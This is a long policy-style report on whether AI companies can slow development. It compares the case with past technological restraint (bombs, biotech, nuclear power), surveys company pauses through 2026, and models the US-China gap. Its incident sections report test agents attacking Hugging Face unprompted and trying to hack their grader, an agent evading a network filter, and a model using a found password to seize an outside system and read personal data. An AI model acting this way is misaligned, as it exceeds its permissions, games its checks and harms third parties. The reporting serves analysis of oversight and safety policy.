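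In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme, because it would take three or four years and use materials and workers that they needed for other weapons. The Americans did not know this, and their fear was reasonable. But by late 1944 some of the scientists could see that there was no German bomb to deter. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, asked to leave for that reason, and no other scientist on the project did the same. Work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned for limits on the use of the bomb against Japan, but the petition never reached President Truman, who had bombs dropped on two cities there in August.

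The Americans made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s their intelligence services expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1961. In 1961 they counted four, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the supposed missile gap at RAND, later wrote that the new count practically demolished the premise of his work. The United States still continued its missile build-up.

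Fear of Germany could have sped up the bomb by as much as a decade, though the effect is hard to estimate. Few governments would have spent so much on an unproven weapon in peacetime, and the Soviet Union had stolen many of the American designs before it tested its first bomb in 1949. The effect could also have been smaller, because British scientists had already concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the Cold War might have given governments a new reason to build one within a few years. Either way, the date depended on a false belief about Germany, so physics alone can't have determined it.

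*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an earlier study by Grace, which found that Szilard's campaign to stop physicists from publishing had limited or ambiguous success. During the war, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project, because they feared others would follow him.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | What they gave up | How long restraint held | Who defected | What ended it |
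|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists, then the NIH | Months of work and possible priority | Seven months, then strict rules for several years | Nobody known during the moratorium; one laboratory in 1977 | A planned conference, then evidence of low risk |
| Human cloning | Legislatures, funders and doctors | An option that few people wanted | About 30 years so far | Nobody with proof | Still in force |
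| Germline editing | Scientists, then legislatures | Some protection against inherited disease | Three years before the breach, and since | He Jiankui in 2018 | Still in force, but under pressure |
| Biological weapons | Nixon, then governments by treaty | Weapons of doubtful use to a nuclear power | Since 1969 in the United States | The Soviet Union, until about 1992 | Still in force |
| Nuclear power | Voters, ministers and regulators in each country | In Germany, billions of dollars and about 1,000 lives a year | Decades in Italy and the United States | France and others never took part | Weakening as demand for electricity grows |
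| Atomic bomb | Roosevelt and his advisers, at scientists' urging | Nothing | No restraint on the work | Only Rotblat left the race | The race continued against a new rival |

### Cases that go missing

Any such table is a biased sample. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember weapons that exist better than those nobody built. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft and a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. When people hear about an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. People must also have dropped some ideas without leaving any record.

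Other biases make restraint look more common than it is. People who collect examples of restraint are looking for it, and nobody has counted the tempting technologies that developers pursued at full speed, so we can't calculate a success rate. Some of the examples are not deliberate restraint. Grace mentions that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Maas mentions English investors who avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These cases count against the idea that inventions arrive as soon as they are possible, but they don't show that people can hold back a technology on purpose.

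Restraint can also appear to have worked because cheating has not yet been discovered. In 1985 a researcher could easily have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success while the secret Soviet programme was thriving.

There is also little evidence behind the longer lists. AI Impacts has investigated three cases in depth, and its page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the many others as only plausible.

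### Was there always a substitute?

Barnett and colleagues think people have only held back technologies that had good substitutes or slow benefits. The cases above fit this claim better than Grace's list might suggest. Italy could import gas, Nixon had nuclear weapons, and parents can have their embryos tested. Recombinant DNA had no substitute, but the scientists paused for only seven months, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible.

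Geoengineering is a harder case for them. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year of damage from global warming. It could work within months or a few years, much faster than cutting emissions. Yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments. The example is weak because it is unclear who could have captured the benefit, since a country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals. AI Impacts admits that all three of its cases have this problem. AI companies don't, because they can charge for what they make.

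Both sides of the debate can cite nuclear weapons, the determinists' best example. Maas reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have the weapons today. Some of the countries that stopped had an American promise of protection as a kind of substitute, but their leaders still had a choice. Their restraint limited the spread of nuclear weapons and may have prevented wars, but it did not prevent the weapons from existing, because that would have required every capable state to abstain. Likewise, most countries can decline to build frontier AI without affecting its pace.

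The determinist reply therefore has some force against a permanent ban on AI that is both useful and militarily important, but much less against a slowdown, because the cases include several delays and the argument about substitutes does not address timing.

### Where AI fits

Critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology say that AI has too many uses, is too easy to hide and depends too much on private companies. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, replies that the comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show which policies will not transfer to AI. Comparisons with the other technologies can be useful in the same way.

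AI's high cost makes an agreement on restraint easier, because only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. The biologists' agreement of 1974 also needed few members. But the biologists depended on one main funder that could withdraw its money, while AI companies have many investors. Better algorithms also make any given level of capability cheaper each year, so an agreement to keep developers from reaching that level would need more members over time.

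A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a nuclear plant, but its purpose is much easier to hide. AI Impacts points out that outsiders might not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine. The Soviet institutes were similar, in that outsiders could see the buildings but not the work done inside them.

AI has military value, which makes it more like the atomic bomb than like cloning. Governments that expect a decisive weapon may race on weak evidence of a rival's project, as the Americans did, and may distrust a rival that has really stopped, as the Soviets did. A government that fears a foreign AI project should therefore find out whether the project exists and decide in advance what evidence would persuade it to slow down. Such evidence may still have little effect once people have spent years on the work, as happened with Rotblat's colleagues.

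AI differs most from the technologies that were successfully held back in how quickly it brings economic rewards. A cloned child would take decades to benefit anyone's economy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought new types of nuclear plant were at least a decade from large-scale use. An AI company can sell a model soon after training it and spend the income on the next one. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* concludes that it will be harder to win support for regulating AI than it was for nuclear power. Maas agrees that AI lacks several features that helped restrain past technologies, such as a long and uncertain development path with nothing profitable to sell along the way.

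Accidents could change the politics of AI. Chernobyl and Fukushima turned voters against nuclear power within months, although in Germany the reaction may have caused more deaths than it prevented. Officials who block something risky seldom get blamed for the lost benefits, which is one reason restrictions on medicine and nuclear power have lasted. AI has no comparable regulator yet, and it has not caused an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

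AI might also need a higher standard of compliance. The rule against germline editing survived He Jiankui's violation because the harm was limited to a few children. If a single very capable model could endanger everyone, as AI Impacts considers possible, a rule could fail completely even if only one developer broke it.

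## Checking the claim against what AI companies did

AI companies have held back several times since 2019, usually for weeks or months and usually without other companies joining them. If competition left them no choice, holding back should have done them serious harm, or rivals should have made it pointless.

### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and the warning about the model was the first of many.

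By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing power. They worked from OpenAI's description and finished about six months after the announcement, so OpenAI could have kept such a model from the public for about six months at most. OpenAI had no product to sell, so it gave up little except some goodwill among researchers who accused it of seeking publicity.

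Google held back for much longer. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but offered neither to the general public. Two of the engineers behind them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's head of AI research reportedly told staff that errors would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google was "caught flat-footed" despite what should have been a years-long head start. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back.

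Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely known, Anthropic explained that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up the field, and that it was now releasing it because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

These decisions had a larger effect than a determinist would expect. If LaMDA was good enough for the public in May 2021, a few companies' caution delayed popular chatbots by about 18 months. It may have delayed later models too, because ChatGPT's success attracted much of the money that has since paid for computing power. But the delay could last only while every company with such a model held back, and Google and Anthropic both released their own chatbots within four months of OpenAI's release. Google was also protecting a very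 profitable search business, so its caution is weak evidence that companies will make sacrifices for safety.

Being late did not ruin either company. Google recovered, although Siegler thinks it has since fallen behind again. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, compared with more than $40 billion at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

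### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

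No frontier company agreed to the six-month pause. Google disclosed in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk announced a new AI company in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If that fully described OpenAI's plans, a pause would have delayed the company little, yet it did not offer one even on condition that Google did the same. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for anyone to slow down.

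Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. In his view, models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Even if a pause would have achieved little, that does not show that the companies were unable to pause. Amodei also overlooks work that did not require better models. For example, engineers could have spent six months of 2023 protecting model weights against theft, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying training in 2026.

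### A pledge to pause, and its removal

Anthropic preferred a conditional promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models and committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had in place. Such a policy lets a company keep racing until its models reach a level of danger defined in advance, so the policy's value depends on whether those definitions stay fixed.

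They did not stay entirely fixed. Anthropic's 2023 policy had promised to define the fourth level by the time the company reached the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its policy did say which capabilities would require the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original had also promised detailed tests for warning signs, and that these were still missing.

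A month before that release, Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* described the technology's progress as driven by forces too powerful to stop. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. He thought people could still choose the order in which they built things, how they used them and how they introduced them to society, but he did not include speed among these choices.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. That worry is reasonable for a company that isn't in the lead, but Anthropic had just built the most capable model in the industry.

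The model was Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access and told everyone else that the model was too dangerous to release. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic's own staff could use an early version during those months, so the delay slowed the company's sales but not necessarily its AI development.

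In 2026 Anthropic deleted its pledge to pause, but then held back more than it ever had while the pledge was in force. Outsiders could not have predicted either change from the written policy, so such policies are a poor basis for a rival's decision to hold back.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. According to Amodei, they also tried to hack the program grading them.

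OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Siegler noted that the company called this "pacing", but that cynics thought OpenAI and Anthropic might want to shut out competitors or cut spending before going public, or might simply have run out of computing power.

Six days after restarting the large run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times reported that within about two weeks, Astra accounted for 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, while Anthropic's Claude Fable had 8%. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. OpenAI might have won these customers sooner without the pause, but it did not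 lose its place in the market.

OpenAI's next interruption was harder to dismiss as a minor sacrifice. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A week later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, and a month later Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered it clearly the best model available. OpenAI's caution seems to have helped a rival take the lead, at least for a while.

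Anthropic also had incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that a partner's error left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems during tests. One model found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system, and read someone's personal data. Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Accidents gave both companies a reason to stop that they could explain to investors and staff, which general worry about the future had rarely done.

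### What the people inside described

In late July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

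Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, described a similar problem when he explained why he left. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes him on colleagues who feel that their companies are "trapped in a race". As they see it, they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will take their place if they stop.

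The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported critics' reply that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The objection is unfair to most of the signatories, who do not decide what their employers train, but fairer to the executives among them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, partly agreed with the critics, since he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

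Insiders know the pressure best, but they also have an obvious reason to blame it on their rivals. Gao's remark is still true of stopping, but it soon became out of date about slowing down. OpenAI paused some training the next month, and Anthropic later postponed its next model. Neither company required others to do the same.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei's public requests grew stronger during 2026. Early in the year he wanted governments to start by requiring transparency. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that this was dangerously slow for someone who expected powerful AI within one or two years. In June Amodei asked for governments to have the power to block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. On 12 September he called for slower progress in AI capabilities.

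His two reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Slowing down also seemed more useful than it had in 2023, because researchers could now learn from models that actually misbehaved. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

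None of these reasons involves weaker competition. OpenAI was closer behind Anthropic in September 2026 than it had been in the spring, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Amodei had changed his mind about how much a slowdown was worth. His claim in 2025 that the forces were too powerful to stop may have been partly a judgment that stopping wasn't worth it. He still regards a full stop as infeasible, and most of his September plan requires other companies or governments to act, but he no longer treats the speed of AI development as fixed.

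Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to three sources cited by The Straits Times, the company had been weighing a new release to counter Astra's momentum. Anthropic said the call to slow down was aimed mainly at future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers could soon train. This position is coherent, because a release does not in itself change the pace, but Amodei had not limited his call to such models. He had written, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

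### The delay of Anthropic's next model

Anthropic first disclosed the delay of its next frontier model among the risks listed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. It wrote that it had postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect the weights against theft. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve both the model's security and its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

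Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security research. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

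Tech Trenches doubts that any of this matters much. People outside Anthropic did not see the original date in November and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety research during the 14 days. Meanwhile, its products arrived on schedule. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

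One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on their later stages of training anyway, which would make the "delay" a normal gap between runs. Another reader thought a staff member would expose such a public lie, and a third pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

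The claim that Anthropic invented the delay is unconvincing. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is much harder to rule out that the delay was a normal gap, since an outsider would need the original schedule and a log of how Anthropic used the chips instead. If Anthropic used them to test new algorithms or do more reinforcement learning on existing models, its capabilities could have kept growing at nearly the usual rate. Embedded evaluators could check this, but so far the public has only Anthropic's account.

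Tech Trenches also observes that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising. This is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic launched products so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come within a few weeks of a launch. The blog's better argument is that Anthropic made more modest proposals in private. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

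### What holding back cost

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that pauses in training could delay revenue. The warning is plausible because customers move quickly to better models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

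A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Suppose it kept growing at that rate, and that postponing the next model by six weeks put the whole growth curve six weeks behind. Six weeks is 6/13 of a quarter, so revenue at any time would be lower than it would otherwise have been by

1 − 1/1.45^(6/13) ≈ 16%.

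At the third quarter's level of sales, that would be a loss of about $2.6 billion a quarter for as long as the lag lasted. The actual loss would be smaller if existing models kept selling well or if better security attracted customers. It would be larger if customers who left did not come back.

Anthropic can afford a loss of that size. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. A much longer delay would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing power over the next seven to ten years, and would owe most of that even if it didn't need the chips. Spread evenly, the payments come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $67 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If its revenue fell while its rivals released better models, Anthropic could soon be in financial trouble.

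Anthropic chose to sign those contracts because it assumed that it would grow very fast, and they now make it expensive to grow more slowly. An executive who cites them as a reason not to slow down is describing real competitive pressure, but her own company helped to create it. A company that wanted to keep the option of slowing down could pay more for contracts that it can cancel.

Rivals did not wait for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between the middle of October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that Google saw no need to copy Anthropic's restraint, but not that it took advantage of it, because Google had presumably finished most of the work before it could have known about the delay.

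Share prices are limited evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). They rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's second essay, but an index provider was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that day, which obliged many funds to buy, and investors had known about the delay for five weeks. The prospectus had revealed it along with slower growth and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, so no price movement can be attributed to the delay alone. Investors were evidently willing to buy shares in a company that had slowed down for a month or two, though they might have paid more for one that hadn't.

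Company leaders also sometimes chose caution despite fear of how investors would react. Amodei called for slower progress when his company was close to a public offering, and shares in AI companies fell sharply afterwards. Altman said the same day that concerns about safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". As Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out, OpenAI had already signalled that it was unlikely to be ready in 2026, so it probably gave up little by waiting.

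### How much room the companies had

| Occasion | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | 9 months |
| Google's LaMDA, 2021–23 | General release | 22 months |
| Claude, 2022–23 | General release | About a year |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
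| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | No new date announced when OpenAI shelved it |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026–27 | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks |

Companies have held back finished models for months or years, but the known delays to training have lasted only weeks. The pace of AI depends mainly on training and research, so the longer delays are weaker evidence about pace than they seem, though they do show that a company can give up customers and survive. The claim that any pause would be fatal is false for training delays of up to about six weeks, and probably for somewhat longer ones. There is no evidence either way about a training delay of a year.

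The people who run these companies also have more freedom from shareholders' demands for growth than is usually assumed. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot vote to make the company hurry. Investors can still sell their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and to keep employees whose pay depends on the share price. Even very rich companies sometimes decline to lead. Siegler notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon both said in 2026 that they were comfortable with others being ahead at the frontier, although this is easier for them because both companies have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI.

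A reader of StanislavKrym's post uses invented numbers to reconstruct one of Anthropic's reasons for going no further, which has little to do with money. If the company believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only a 60% chance when a rival leads, it should stay in the race, even though a 20% risk of disaster is appalling. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but every company that considers itself the most careful can use it, and most of them can't be right. It also only rules out giving up the lead, so it is compatible with any delay shorter than the lead. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would not pace the frontier on its own, and that it would lose to its rivals unless its models learned to improve themselves.

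Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restraint. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, although it withheld its best model, Mythos, for much of that time. It might have grown faster if it had sold Mythos in February, or an attack carried out with Mythos might have set it back by years. OpenAI might have responded to an early release by rushing out its own model. The benefits of restraint are just as hard to measure, because nobody can count the accidents that a delay prevented.

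The delays that happen are also a biased sample, because a company is most likely to hold back when it has little to lose, such as when it has a lead, a shortage of chips or a recent accident to explain. Google had the best chatbots when it kept them in the laboratory, and Anthropic had a lead of several months when it withheld Mythos. The companies in these cases probably lost less by holding back than a company in third place would.

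## Estimating what China would do if the United States slowed down

American politicians who object to a slowdown usually worry more about the country than about any one company. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, giving the standard argument that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Trump rejected the calls for restraint in September 2026 for the same reason, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

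The argument assumes that Chinese companies would keep their present pace if American ones slowed down. Testing this requires knowing how far behind China is, how much of its progress depends on American models, and how much of the American lead a slowdown would use up. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, combined estimates of all three. It concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, which strengthens the case that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

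### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

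Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. He suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) cites a Stanford figure of 2.7% for the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models, but a few points could represent many months of work if most models already score close to the maximum on a test.

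Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which would make the true gap about nine months.

These are all backward-looking gaps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts them with the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if China covers the distance as fast as the United States did, and that depends partly on how much help China gets from American work.

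### What China gains by following

*Drafting* means gaining from a leader's work by following it, as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. The best-known method is *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. Chinese companies can also read about new methods, steal secrets, or buy training environments for much less a few months after American companies have paid full price.

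The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, tried to estimate how far behind China would be without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP used the past relationship between computing power and capability to calculate that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

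The worked example earlier in this report gives nearly the same answer. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth

log 16 / log 15 ≈ 1.02 years,

or a little over 12 months. This assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms, so it already gives China the benefit of ideas that spread freely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* is more generous to the United States and equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years.

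IFP then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. On the same logarithmic scale, recovering half the lead is equivalent to cutting the 16-fold disadvantage to fourfold. In effect, IFP is claiming that distillation lets a Chinese company get the same result with a quarter of the computing power.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from patchy evidence. When researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 by training smaller models on its outputs, they reduced the compute needed several-fold on a test of science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. The large difference suggests that some of the gain is specific to certain tasks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces compute needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it. According to Hindustan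 Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

Some people who study Chinese models think these estimates are too high. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models help a new model start to reason but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. That suggests a large effort at distillation, but it doesn't show how much the firms gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined an earlier set of Anthropic's accusations and judged the impact "very mixed". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, because it wants Congress to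 outlaw industrial-scale distillation.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report says he wanted to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites another report, in which he argued that copying Claude could help ByteDance close the gap but would hardly let it get ahead.

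ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than 6.5 months. If the true gap is nine months, as it also guesses, China would be more than 15 months behind without drafting, compared with the 13 months that compute implies. The estimates may differ because the compute calculation leaves out other American advantages, such as better-paid researchers, or because one of the adjustments is too large.

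### What a slowdown would cost

A simple model, which is not ChinaTalk's, makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose that China would be 13 months behind if it relied only on its own resources, and that drafting recovers *k* months for every month that released American models are ahead. The actual gap is then *g* = 13 − *kg*. A gap of 6.5 months, which is 80,000 Hours' figure and close to Epoch AI's, implies that *k* = 1.

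Now suppose that the United States limits research and gives up *D* months of progress, while China's own resources keep improving as before. The gap becomes

*g* = (13 − *D*) / (1 + *k*).

If American companies lose six months of progress (*D* = 6), the United States' lead shrinks from 6.5 months to 3.5. It shrinks by three months instead of six because Chinese companies have less to copy. China takes the lead only when *D* passes 13, which American companies would reach after working at half speed for 26 months.

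Because the scale is logarithmic, limits on compute would shorten the American lead less than one might expect. If American companies gave up half their computing power, their advantage in compute would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and they would lose a quarter of the 13 months. If they gave up three-quarters of their computing power, they would lose half of the 13 months.

A limit that stayed in place for years would shrink the American lead further as China added chips, but China cannot add them quickly. In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited IFP estimates that American production in 2026 would equal 6.89 million of NVIDIA's B300 chips, at least 43 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on research would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

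Delaying releases has a different effect. Suppose that American companies keep developing at full speed but release each model six months later. Chinese companies can then learn only from older models, so *g* = 13 − *k*(*g* − 6). With *k* = 1, the true American lead grows to 9.5 months, but the gap between released models shrinks to 3.5 months, so anyone who compared released models would think that China was catching up. A government that did not expect this might panic and abandon the policy.

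ChinaTalk likewise expects that delaying releases would preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. The model probably overestimates the widening, because information can leak through theft and gossip before a release. More importantly, delaying releases is not pacing, though it does give people time to test an AI system before the public can use it.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the results change with different assumptions about China.

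| Assumption | Gap now (months) | Gap after the US gives up 6 months of progress | Lost progress at which China takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months behind without drafting, which recovers half | 6.5 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Drafting works half as well | 8.7 | 4.7 | 13 |
| China loses the chips it rents abroad | 7.2 | 4.2 | 14.3 |
| Drafting has recovered only 2 months | 6.5 | 1.9 | 8.5 |

Better protection against distillation could widen the gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months, close to the forecasting model's 8.7 months. But Anthropic expects attackers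 to find ways around the defences. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to conceal its work as a coding agent, since customers can see which files it edits and which commands it runs. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have benefited most from following American ones in coding.

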